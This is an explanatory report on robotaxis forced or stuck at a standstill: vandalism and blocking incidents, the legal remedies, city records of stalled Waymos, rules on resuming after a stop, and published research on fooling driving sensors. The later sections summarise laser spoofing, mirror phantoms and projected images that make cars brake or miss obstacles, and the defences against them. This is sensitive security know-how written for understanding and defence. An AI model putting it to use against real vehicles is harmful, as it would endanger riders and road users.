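Obstruction better describes what happened in Denver. Colorado law forbids a person without legal privilege from blocking a street or making it unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous to pass. A prosecutor would have to prove one of those effects, which may be difficult if other traffic could get round the two cars. California has a related offence of wilfully and maliciously obstructing "the free movement of any person" in a public place. This fits a robotaxi with a rider better than an empty one,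 though it could also cover obstructing a driver stuck behind an empty one.

Police may simply end the obstruction. Motor1's *Austin group fights Waymo* describes a group that blocked a Waymo in Austin, Texas, until officers made them move away. A woman filming the incident said that one of the men grabbed her phone and injured her finger. She thought the police did not take it seriously. They dealt with the incident mainly as a traffic problem.

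At least as the laws are worded, stopping a car without lasting damage fits tampering or obstruction fairly well, but fits vandalism badly. No court tested that reading in the cases here. Tampering and obstruction are also minor offences, and a busy prosecutor may not think it worth charging someone who stopped a car with a few cones.

### Suing instead

A company can also sue, as Reinert implied when he called the Denver case a civil matter. Waymo had already done so in San Francisco. Dodds's *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* describes two lawsuits from July 2024 that together sought about $271,000. One, against Burton, covered 19 cars this time and sought around $22,000 in compensation plus $66,000 in punitive damages. The other accused a Tesla owner, Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman, of deliberately ramming a Waymo from behind, then ramming it again as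 it tried to pull over. Waymo sought around $46,000 in compensation and $137,000 in further damages from him, and wanted him to remove a post on X that it considered defamatory.

Both suits involved physical damage. If someone only makes a car stop, the closest claim is probably trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. An owner can win such a claim even if the property is undamaged, as long as the interference deprived them of its use for a substantial time. Stopping a car for an afternoon might qualify, but stopping it for five minutes probably would not, and the lost fares would be far less than the legal fees.

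Waymo would also have to identify the Denver man first. If it did, a court order requiring him to stay away from its cars would be worth more to the company than $2,000.

### When people are inside

Hunley was unharmed and fairly calm after the Denver attack, but riders in San Francisco have described worse. In January 2026 Doug Fulop and two companions were in a Waymo when a man began pounding on the windows. He screamed that he wanted to murder them for "giving money to a robot", according to The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car is a reminder*. "We felt helpless," Fulop said. Fulop was sure the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of alternating. In May 2026 another San Francisco rider said he was stuck inside for about ten minutes while vandals smashed the car.

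NBC Bay Area reported that in the autumn of 2024, two men stopped a robotaxi in San Francisco just by standing in front of it, then repeatedly asked the woman inside for her phone number. She did not go to the police because she didn't think they would do anything. In another incident that autumn, a group surrounded a car and sprayed graffiti on it while three women visiting from Los Angeles screamed inside. The car stayed still, so the women called Waymo's support line. The car eventually drove on.

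A human taxi driver in these situations could back away, edge forward or shout, and few people would blame the driver for frightening an attacker while escaping. A robotaxi that waits for people to move lets an attacker control how long the rider is stuck. Remote assistants can suggest a way out, but there may be none when people are standing on every side.

There are reasons to make the cars cautious. People surround cars for innocent reasons, such as when a concert lets out, and software that pushed through a hostile group might one day do the same to a harmless one by mistake. The closed car also gives a rider some protection. Hunley felt safe in his, and a rider who gets out has to face whoever is outside. But that protection lasts only until a window breaks. If Fulop judged his attacker correctly, his safety depended on how soon the car could leave or help could arrive, and the ten minutes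 reported in May is a long time to wait for either.

Waymo spokesman Dan Mahoney responded publicly to the Denver attacks, saying, "Vandalism of any kind is unacceptable." He said the company works with local police, supports any enforcement that officers consider appropriate, and puts the trust and safety of the community first. His reply dealt with punishing attackers and did not cover what the car should do for its rider during an attack.

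The people a company sends to deal with a stopped car are also at risk. In its suit against Piterman, Waymo alleged that he threatened the representative who came to the scene.

An offence is more serious, and in some ways easier to define, when the car has a rider. Threatening or assaulting a rider is a crime even if the car is not damaged. Holding someone against their will may be false imprisonment, which in Colorado means knowingly confining or detaining another person without consent or legal authority. The two men who blocked the woman's car in San Francisco clearly knew she was there, because they were talking to her. In Denver, Hunley's remark that the man had probably not noticed him would help the defence. A defendant might also argue that a rider who can open the door is not confined, though that argument is weaker if the defendant is standing outside the door.

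### A prank that used only orders

In October 2025 a prank by Riley Walz sent about 50 Waymos to a dead-end street near Coit Tower in San Francisco. Walz is known for playful technical projects, and according to Hoodline (2025) one of them is a phone on a pole in the Mission District that identifies songs playing in the street below.

Walz's prank involved no tampering. Customers ordered rides and the cars went where they were sent, without anyone blocking them or misleading their sensors. The prank was still denial of service, because cars sent to a dead end as a joke could not serve anyone else. It diverted more cars than the Denver man had attacked in nearly three months.

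A company can deal with this in its booking software, for example by limiting how many cars it sends to one short street at a time, without making any car less careful around people or cones. Anyone who orders a ride also uses an account, which gives the company a starting point for finding out who was responsible. In Denver, by contrast, Waymo still doesn't know the man's name, even though it has plenty of video of his face.

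### The cases side by side

A dash in the table means that the accounts described above give no clear information. The criminal and civil claims are allegations.

| Case | Trigger | Duration | People inside | Motive | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, autumn 2026 | Corolla in front, cones around the car, then eggs | — | At least one rider, in one incident | Perhaps competition with Lyft drivers | No charge by 3 December; officials still looking |
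| San Francisco, July 2025 (Quinn) | Man on the hood, cone on the sensors | — | — | — | Part of a four-count vandalism case |
| San Francisco, August 2025 (Quinn) | Man stomping on the windscreen | — | One passenger | — | Part of the same case |
| San Francisco, June 2024 (Burton) | Slashed tyres | — | Riders in some cars | — | 17 vandalism counts and a civil suit |
| San Francisco, autumn 2024 | Two men standing in front | — | One woman | Harassment | She filed no police report |
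| San Francisco, autumn 2024 | Group spraying graffiti | Until the car eventually moved | Three women | — | — |
| San Francisco, January 2026 (Fulop) | Man pounding on the windows | — | Three people | Anger at paying "a robot" | — |
| San Francisco, May 2026 | Vandals smashing the car | About ten minutes, by the rider's account | One rider | — | — |
| Austin | Group blocking the car | Until police arrived | — | — | Police moved the group on |
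| San Francisco, October 2025 (Walz) | Ride orders to a dead end | No forced stop | None needed | Prank | — |

Only one row has a duration in minutes, and it comes from a frightened rider.

### How cases come to light

Several of these incidents became public because someone filmed or posted them. Dramatic attacks are more likely to become known this way, as are attacks with a rider in the car, because riders have phones and a reason to record what happens. Briefly stopping an empty car late at night probably leaves no record outside Waymo's logs. The known cases therefore probably make forced stops look more violent and less common than they are.

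Police records are also incomplete. Waymo reported seven of its roughly 30 Denver incidents to the police, and the woman harassed in San Francisco reported hers to NBC Bay Area. Even fewer incidents lead to criminal charges, and those skew towards broken glass and slashed tyres. Someone relying only on court files would conclude that forced stops nearly always involve damage.

For a CNN investigation, reporters combined government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. But according to SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026), the investigation was mostly about mistakes that the cars allegedly made themselves, such as entering construction zones or failing to yield to pedestrians. The investigation doesn't count the stops that outsiders forced.

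Without such a count, the rate of attacks per mile can't be calculated, even though the mileage is available. Stumpf puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million driverless miles, growing by 4 million a week. The 30 Denver incidents can't stand in for the missing count, because one man carried them out in one autumn, while the mileage covers every city and year of driverless service. Dividing the total mileage by those incidents would give a misleading figure of one attack every 9 million miles.

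An estimate for Denver alone is very different. Waymo has over 100 cars there. If they drive as much as the average car in Waymo's whole fleet, which the company put at 3,000 in February, they cover about 130,000 miles a week, or about 1.5 million between the September launch and late November. That would be about one attack every 50,000 miles. Most of the inputs are rough, and cars in a new service probably drive less than those in an established one. Even a precise figure would mainly reflect how often one man in a Corolla threw eggs at the cars, and it could drop to zero if he stopped.

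## Records of what a stopped robotaxi costs and how it gets moving again

Cities, regulators and companies have better records of unintended robotaxi stops than of forced ones. The unintended stops give a rough idea of the disruption a forced stop can cause, because an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi is delayed just as long whether a prankster or a software problem stopped the car.

### What San Francisco counted in 2023

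By September 2023, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had counted more than 600 incidents of driverless cars interfering with traffic, public transport or emergency services. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), presented this total along with the distances driven in the city, about three million miles by Cruise and one million by Waymo. If the figures cover the same period, there was roughly one incident every 6,700 miles.

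The city had also counted more than 50 incidents of driverless cars impeding first responders by 7 August 2023. Both totals are rough. The city learned of incidents from 911 calls, staff reports, news stories and social media, according to a later presentation by SFCTA (2023), so it probably missed many brief stops. The totals also include problems other than stopped cars, such as cars driving over fire hoses, which endangers the firefighters using them. They don't show how long each car blocked the road or who moved it.

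In August 2023, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues spoke for the city's fire, police and transport departments before the California Public Utilities Commission (*CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). They said the operators did not disclose how many unexpected stops occurred, so the city did not know the number.

The commission has since defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so it should cover a car stopped by a cone as well as by a fault. Waymo includes stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the commission but claims they are confidential. The commission therefore probably has the best evidence of how often robotaxis get stuck, but San Francisco can't see it.

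### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) voluntarily released some of its stoppage data for that day in a filing to the commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition.

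Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer before proceeding. The answer usually comes quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

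Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times report, says nearly 1,600 robotaxis froze. At most 829 cars stopped, about two times each on average.

After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders had moved two cars.

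Waymo's filing doesn't give the length of the stops. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and perhaps much longer. They weren't blocking a road for all of that time because, as Waymo points out, the count includes cars parked out of the way and cars waiting behind other traffic.

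The 1,593 stops average fewer than three a minute over eleven hours, but that average understates the assistants' workload. Requests surged in the early evening, and the count leaves out every request that an assistant answered within two minutes. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty a couple of months later, and they also had to serve its other cities.

The city's own records show what some of these stops cost. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the city's fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, one of which lost 41 minutes. The fire department's dispatch records add three cases:

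- The first crew to reach the substation fire found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so that more crews could get in.
- A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another Waymo blocked the street in front of a crew on its way to a fire. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo was still on hold ten minutes later.

Most of the 42 reports came from the public, and the city believes its staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides evidently did not clear the cars that were already stuck.

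The city concedes that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. The ambulance got stuck behind one particular Waymo, though that explanation may well be true of the traffic as a whole.

The 96 percent figure is less reassuring for forced stops, because most of the cars in the power cut needed only an answer from an assistant or a gap in the traffic. A car with a cone on its hood needs someone to remove the cone, so it is more likely to need a visit. A cone may therefore stop a car for longer than a dark traffic light did, though it stops only one car at a time.

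### Wuhan, Austin and the Fourth of July

Mass stops have also happened outside Waymo and San Francisco. In 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis failed in Wuhan, China.

A single car can also do harm if it stops in the wrong place. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Three people died, including the gunman, and 14 were injured. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo standing across the road and blocking emergency vehicles. A police officer soon arrived and had to spend time moving the car during the emergency. The report does not give the length of the delay or suggest that it changed the outcome for any of the victims.

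The trouble took longer to clear on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. According to The Star, Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could order rides, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck cars. The centre still received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began.

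ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. Shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock. Several Waymos ran out of battery power, so a car that was at first only waiting in a queue could end up disabled. Tow trucks couldn't reach the stalled Waymos through the traffic, and the city's emergency management department said it took two hours to clear them.

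The robotaxis also got in each other's way. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays an account of a line of Waymos that waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that if the first car in a line can't determine how to proceed, "the rest turn into paperweights". The evidence is thin, and the union has criticised Waymo, but if Gebler is right, one forced stop could immobilise several cars.

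Waymo accepted that its cars "contributed to congestion" that night but said several factors were to blame. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Star that such failures were foreseeable because large crowds are part of a normal weekend in a big city.

### From the first alert to the tow truck

Recovery usually starts when the stuck car sends a request for help. But Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told The Star that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble, so they send no request. Someone on the street then has to report the problem.

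Calling a robotaxi company can be difficult in an emergency. At a meeting in August 2023, Darius Luttropp of the San Francisco Fire Department said that firefighters often have no phone with them at a scene. Nicole Jones, a police commander, said that California had authorised 41 companies and that officers might have to deal with a different phone number and set of instructions for each. Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023) reports both complaints.

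If firefighters are already beside the car, they begin with hand signals. When those fail, they try to speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and the company's representative tries to reposition the car remotely. If that also fails, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car out of the way. Hand signals would normally be enough with a human driver. According to SFMTA slides, eye contact, simple gestures and conversation with a driver are much faster than the substitutes.

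Dispatchers have to use Waymo's hotline. During the power cut they made 31 calls to it, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total and averaged five minutes each. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

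Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. That should help, but reaching someone does not by itself move the car. In the case of the delayed ambulance, staff first called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to ask it to move the car, then called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when the field team would arrive.

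| Step | Who acts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The car, a bystander or a dispatcher | Hotline calls in the power cut averaged five minutes; the longest took 53 |
| Remote assistance | Company staff at a distance | Over 96 percent of stops in the power cut ended with the car driving on, after at least two minutes |
| Retrieval | Roadside staff or a tow truck | 62 in the power cut; two hours to clear cars on 4 July |
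| Moving the car on the spot | Police or firefighters | At least four incidents in the power cut, by the city's count |

Waymo knew of only two cars that first responders had moved during the power cut, while the city documented at least four incidents and suspects there were more. Both numbers are small, but the city objects that each incident takes a firefighter or police officer away from an emergency. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of its Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". At the March hearing, Waymo accepted that the city relied too much on first responders to move Waymo's cars.

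Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules. San Francisco disagrees and wants the state to make each company write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it, test it with them in exercises if they ask, and disclose the number, length and location of its stops. Waymo's fixes may prevent another surge of requests about dark traffic lights, but they did not prevent the gridlock on 4 July, which had a different cause. The city's proposals would prepare companies for a wider range of problems, possibly including stops forced by outsiders.

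### Sorting the failures

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sorts published incidents by the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. In a perception failure, the car misses or misreads something, such as the downed wires that some cars drove into. In a planning failure, it makes a poor choice, as when Waymos in Austin pulled over during a storm in places where they partly blocked traffic. Control failures are harder to define, because the category includes both about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023 and a car that drove at night without headlights.

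Tandon and colleagues give two fault labels to seven of their eleven incidents, so the labels often fail to single out one fault. They worked from news reports, hearings and official filings, which seldom show what the software was doing. For the car that blocked an ambulance at the Austin shooting, for example, they blame both perception and planning. Witnesses could see that the car was in the way, but not whether it had failed to recognise the ambulance or had recognised it and found no way to move.

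The selection is also uneven. Five of the eleven incidents come from a single 2024 hearing of the California State Assembly, and one involves a food delivery robot. In at least two, a car kept driving when it should have stopped. The paper describes its incidents as only a small sample, but also as meant to be representative of the problems cars have in dealing with people, and it gives no sampling method to support this. Dramatic cases are again the most likely to be published, so the list can't show how common each kind of failure is. It also includes no stop that somebody caused on purpose.

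Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions, and to recognise who has the authority to give them. They cite a system that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only in controlled conditions. A firefighter could direct a car with this ability without making a phone call.

It could also give outsiders another way to force a stop, since a car that stops for a police officer's raised hand might also stop for a prankster's. The paper partly accounts for this by recommending that the software estimate its confidence both in what a gesture means and in whether the person making it has the right to direct the car. The planner would still need a response for unclear cases, and stopping would again be the cautious choice.

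### What the rules say about leaving a stop

Regulators have paid much more attention to how a car should stop than to what happens afterwards, according to Kröger and Brettin (2026) in *Automated vehicles*. They examined European, German and Swiss rules and the main technical standards, all of which require a car that can no longer manage its driving task to reach a minimal risk condition. They found few instructions for ending that condition.

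The EU's regulation lets a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after the system's own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause "is no longer present". It leaves the takeover procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Under Germany's more specific rules, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic and can suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the car, only a driver who is physically present may do so.

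If the cause of the stop cannot be removed, as with a broken part, someone has to get the car off the road. Kröger and Brettin found no information in the rules on how to do this. They also found nothing specific on partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply, which leave the car able to drive but less protected against another fault.

Kröger and Brettin compiled a list of 27 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. Starting from a cause such as a power failure, the participants asked a series of yes-or-no questions about what the car and its operator could still do, and followed each answer to an outcome. The car could stop safely in most cases, but deciding what to do next was difficult. An operator might have to choose between leaving a car in a motorway lane and moving it with a fault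 that could make it swerve. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps should not drive in places where its only available stop would be unacceptably risky.

Their argument about the gap in the rules is convincing because it rests on the rules themselves. The brainstorming is weaker evidence, and they present their risk comparisons as illustrations, not measurements. They consider only private cars, and acknowledge that fleets would bring further problems, such as too little room on the shoulder for several stopped vehicles. They consider a stop in a city lane less critical than one on a motorway because city traffic is slower. That makes sense for collisions, but it leaves out the delay to an ambulance crew that can't get past.

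Many of the stops in San Francisco may fall outside these rules. A Waymo waiting for an assistant to answer a question about a dark traffic light has not necessarily entered a minimal risk condition, even if it waits for ten minutes. California's definition of a stoppage event covers such a car, but it is a reporting rule and doesn't limit how long the car may stay stopped.

Other rules cover parts of the problem. The draft guidance for the UN's new global regulations lists the places where a car may stop. The British Standards Institution has published a guide with requirements for remote operators and the organisations that employ them. California's AB 1777 covers communication with first responders and geofences to keep cars away from emergency scenes. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" messages, but the company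 would not commit to doing so at the March hearing.

At the federal level, the United States has relied mainly on companies' voluntary safety assessments, though this may be changing. In a letter of 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, described "a clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with emergency workers. His agency has begun to develop federal safety standards for driverless cars. A bill that San Francisco's mayor supports would direct regulators to write a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi. Kröger and Brettin found this kind of detail missing in Europe.

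None of the provisions that Kröger and Brettin quote deals separately with a stop that an outsider causes deliberately. Their own list of reasons comes closer because it includes malicious cyber attacks on traffic management systems and violent behaviour by a car's occupants. It doesn't list tampering by a stranger outside the car, although "objects on the roadway" and unreliable sensor information would cover some of the effects. The safety standards also require manufacturers to consider "foreseeable misuse", and after the cone protests, manufacturers could probably foresee someone putting a cone on the hood.

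The omission matters most when the operator has to confirm that the cause of a stop has gone. This is fairly simple with a cone, because a camera or a person at the scene can show that it is gone. But when someone has used a signal to mislead a sensor, the false reading may disappear while the sender is still nearby. The EU wording, as Kröger and Brettin quote it, doesn't specify whether the cause is the reading or the person. If it is only the reading, the car may set off and have to stop again a few metres later, but if it is the person, the operator may have no way of knowing when the car can leave.

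## Experiments that make sensors report false obstacles or go blind

Security researchers have used lasers, projected pictures and mirrors to make cars stop for obstacles that weren't there, whereas almost every car in the street cases stopped for something real, such as a cone, a Corolla or a man on the hood. The researchers work in laboratories, simulators and closed car parks, mostly with open-source driving software. Their results are better measured than the street cases, but their test setups are less like a robotaxi in traffic.

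### What each sensor measures

A LiDAR sends out a pulse of infrared laser light and times its echo. Because the light travels out and back, the distance to an object is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay before the echo. An echo from 30 metres away arrives after 200 billionths of a second, and a timing error of seven billionths of a second changes the measured distance by about a metre. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, typically ten times a second, and the perception software groups the resulting cloud of points into objects.

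The calculation is correct only if the light is the sensor's own pulse and came straight back. A laser aimed at the sensor can supply a fake echo, and a mirror can redirect the real pulse. In both cases, the sensor records a point where there is nothing. An outsider can also hide a real object by overwhelming its echo with brighter light or by reflecting the pulse away from the object.

A camera records incoming light without emitting any signal, and software recognises shapes in the picture. A single picture contains no direct measurement of distance, so a flat image of a pedestrian can pass for a real one. A bright enough light washes out part of the picture and hides any objects in that area.

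Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo's delay and speed from the change in its frequency. A transmitter that imitates an echo can make the radar report a false object, and radio noise in the same band can hide real echoes.

A false object tends to make a car stop, while hiding a real one tends to cause a collision. If a sensor is blinded, the car should slow down or stop if its software detects the loss, but it may keep driving otherwise. Much of the research on false obstacles concerns LiDAR, which almost all recent robotaxi services use, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023).

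### The early results

Fooling the sensor was easier than fooling the software that interprets its data. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first repeated an existing laser attack on a LiDAR in a bench test. They passed the false points to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and Apollo reported no obstacle. The laser could alter only a slice of the view about 8 degrees wide, which is too narrow to fit a car just ahead.

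The researchers then used a computer to search the patterns of points that the bench laser could produce for those that Apollo's detector would most confidently label as an obstacle. A simple search often got stuck on poor patterns and succeeded 19 percent of the time on average. Starting the search from many positions raised the average to 43 percent. With 60 false points, which the laser could produce reliably, the success rate was about 75 percent.

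A real car can return a thousand points, but 60 were enough to create a false obstacle because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above, lost information about height, and counted reflections from the road as part of the object. One obstacle that began as 20 injected points ended up with 283. Cao and colleagues proposed the obvious fix of filtering out the ground reflections.

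To see what a car would do, the researchers replayed 30 seconds of recorded driving data in Apollo's simulator with the false points added. In one scenario, an obstacle appeared just ahead of the moving car, which went from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. In the other, the car was waiting at a red light and did not move when the light turned green. Apollo could steer around stationary obstacles, but by default it needed 15 metres to do so, and the false one was much closer.

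The braking figure shouldn't be taken literally. Stopping from 43 km/h in a second requires about 1.2 times the force of gravity, which is more than most cars can manage. The simulator didn't model physics and moved the car as Apollo directed, so the experiment shows only that Apollo planned a stop. The freezing scenario is more convincing because a car at a light only has to stay where it is, and a stationary car is easier to aim at.

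Cao and colleagues said they had not shown the attack working on a road, where someone would have to keep a laser aimed at a moving sensor. They also assumed that the attacker knew exactly how Apollo's detector worked. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) dropped that assumption, but its evidence that a false vehicle would cause a hard brake still came from Apollo's simulator.

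Also in 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues reported attacks on cameras in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems). When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked. The car stopped when a road sign flashed briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes another experiment in which a vehicle mistook projected traffic signs for real ones.

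The test used a complete, commercially available Tesla, so it is stronger evidence than a simulator test. But the Tesla's system only assists a human driver, who can see that the road is empty and press the accelerator. A robotaxi has no such driver, but it usually has LiDAR. A flat picture on the road has no solid shape for LiDAR to detect. Nassi and colleagues suggested a camera-only defence that uses software to check whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings look right.

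### Lasers against a moving car

Until recently, nobody had found a way to keep a laser aimed at a car's LiDAR. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed the earlier experiments and found that the fastest target had been moving at 5 km/h, the longest range was 15 metres, and driving software had never been in control of the vehicle. They built a roadside system that finds the LiDAR and keeps the laser pointed at it automatically.

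A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h, while the system aimed its laser at the LiDAR from as far as 110 metres away. The laser made a false wall appear ahead of the car in the sensor's data. When the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, the sensor recorded about 1,000 false points on average. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so software that treated the wall as real would have had to brake hard. Because no software was driving, this test shows only that the false data reached the sensor.

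For the whole-car test, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, the highest speed the test road allowed, when the false wall appeared. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. They give no success rate for these runs. Six years earlier, an attack had immobilised Apollo's simulated car at a traffic light in much the same way.

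Their laser also hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a car moving at 60 km/h at least 96 percent of the time, until the car was 20 metres away. At 5 km/h, the Autoware vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. Hiding an object is more dangerous than faking one but harder to sustain, because the object has to stay hidden scan after scan, while a false wall that lasts for a few scans may be enough to make the car brake hard.

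Newer LiDARs have a good defence against the false wall: they randomise when they fire. The attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire in each direction so that every fake echo arrives at the right moment, and random timing makes that practically impossible. The LiDAR that recorded the false wall was an older type with a fixed firing pattern.

Some newer sensors also fingerprint their light. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between them, and accept an echo only if its gap matches. Sato and colleagues defeated this by firing pulses at the sensor at such a high rate that some matched by chance. In tests on two stationary fingerprinting LiDARs, the method removed at least 96 percent of the points in the targeted part of the view. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, it hid a pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. A more elaborate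 fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or leave less power for detecting distant objects.

Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but they also happen to protect against attackers. They work best against fake obstacles, the attack that matters most for forced stops. Attackers can still erase points from newer sensors' data, though Sato and colleagues say this leaves a random scatter that software should easily recognise. They recommend that the car slow down when it recognises this scatter, so an attacker who can no longer fake a wall might still slow or stop the car by being detected. The team's journal version, *From Lab to Road* (2025), adds detection to the title.

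### Mirrors

A mirror creates false LiDAR points without emitting any signal. The LiDAR's pulse bounces off the mirror, hits a real object, and returns by the same path. The sensor treats that path as a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror, where there is nothing. The object can be the car itself, which then brakes because it detects its own reflection as an obstacle.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors that cost about $60 to create phantom obstacles for a Kia Soul running Autoware. The car drove itself around a closed site at 8 km/h and came to a full stop whenever the attack succeeded. Sometimes the phantom appeared only a few metres away, and the car braked violently in the middle of a turn. Other times it appeared early, and the car stopped well before the turn. They do not report how often the attack failed.

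The phantom didn't have to look much like a car. When it consisted of few points, Autoware labelled it "unknown" but still treated it as an obstacle, which is sensible because an unidentified object may still be solid. Autoware labelled denser phantoms "car", with a confidence of up to 74 percent.

The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to their measurements and used it to insert phantoms in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to zero in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements in their summary, including one that produced only about 25 false points. The crash depends heavily on how the following car drives, and a simple program controlled that car, whereas real drivers sometimes leave more room. The stop is better established because the Kia also stopped on a real road surface,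 although only at walking to jogging speed, in dry weather and with one type of LiDAR.

Randomised timing and fingerprints do nothing against a mirror, because every false point comes from the sensor's own pulse. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) explain in *MirrorGuard* that the usual software checks are also poorly suited to reflections. These checks search for points that violate the rules of what can block what, solid objects that cast no shadow in the LiDAR data, or objects that behave inconsistently over time. Injected laser pulses tend to leave such traces, but a reflection is a genuine measurement and may leave none.

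Their own defence uses the physics of the mirror. It looks for a large flat surface and checks for three things:

- The line from the sensor to a suspicious point must pass through the outline of that surface.
- The surface must be opaque, so nothing directly behind it could have returned the light.
- The point must look dim, because the light has bounced off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, only ρ² survives, so a 90 percent mirror leaves 81 percent.

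The software checks for dimness only in points that appear to lie behind a suspected mirror, because asphalt and shadows are dim too. It confirms these points over several scans before deleting them.

On nine recordings of the real mirror attack, this defense removed 96.3 percent of the phantom's points and kept 99.99 percent of the other points. In a simulation that combined CARLA with Autoware, the car stopped for the phantom in every attack drive without the defense and in none with it. The software takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a sensor that scans ten times a second.

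This is probably the best available result for a defence that prevents the stop as well as the misreading. However, Bouferroum and colleagues did not test it on a moving car that was driving itself. They also did not cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors or the effects of weather. The mirror has to be big and bright enough to find, and it has to stay in view for several scans. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the attack, so no independent team has yet tried to beat the defence. Deleting points is also risky, because a filter that wrongly removes a real obstacle can cause a crash rather than an unnecessary stop. The very high share of untouched points is reassuring, but it would be just as high if the few errors were all concentrated on one obstacle, such as a child.

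### Blinding and interference

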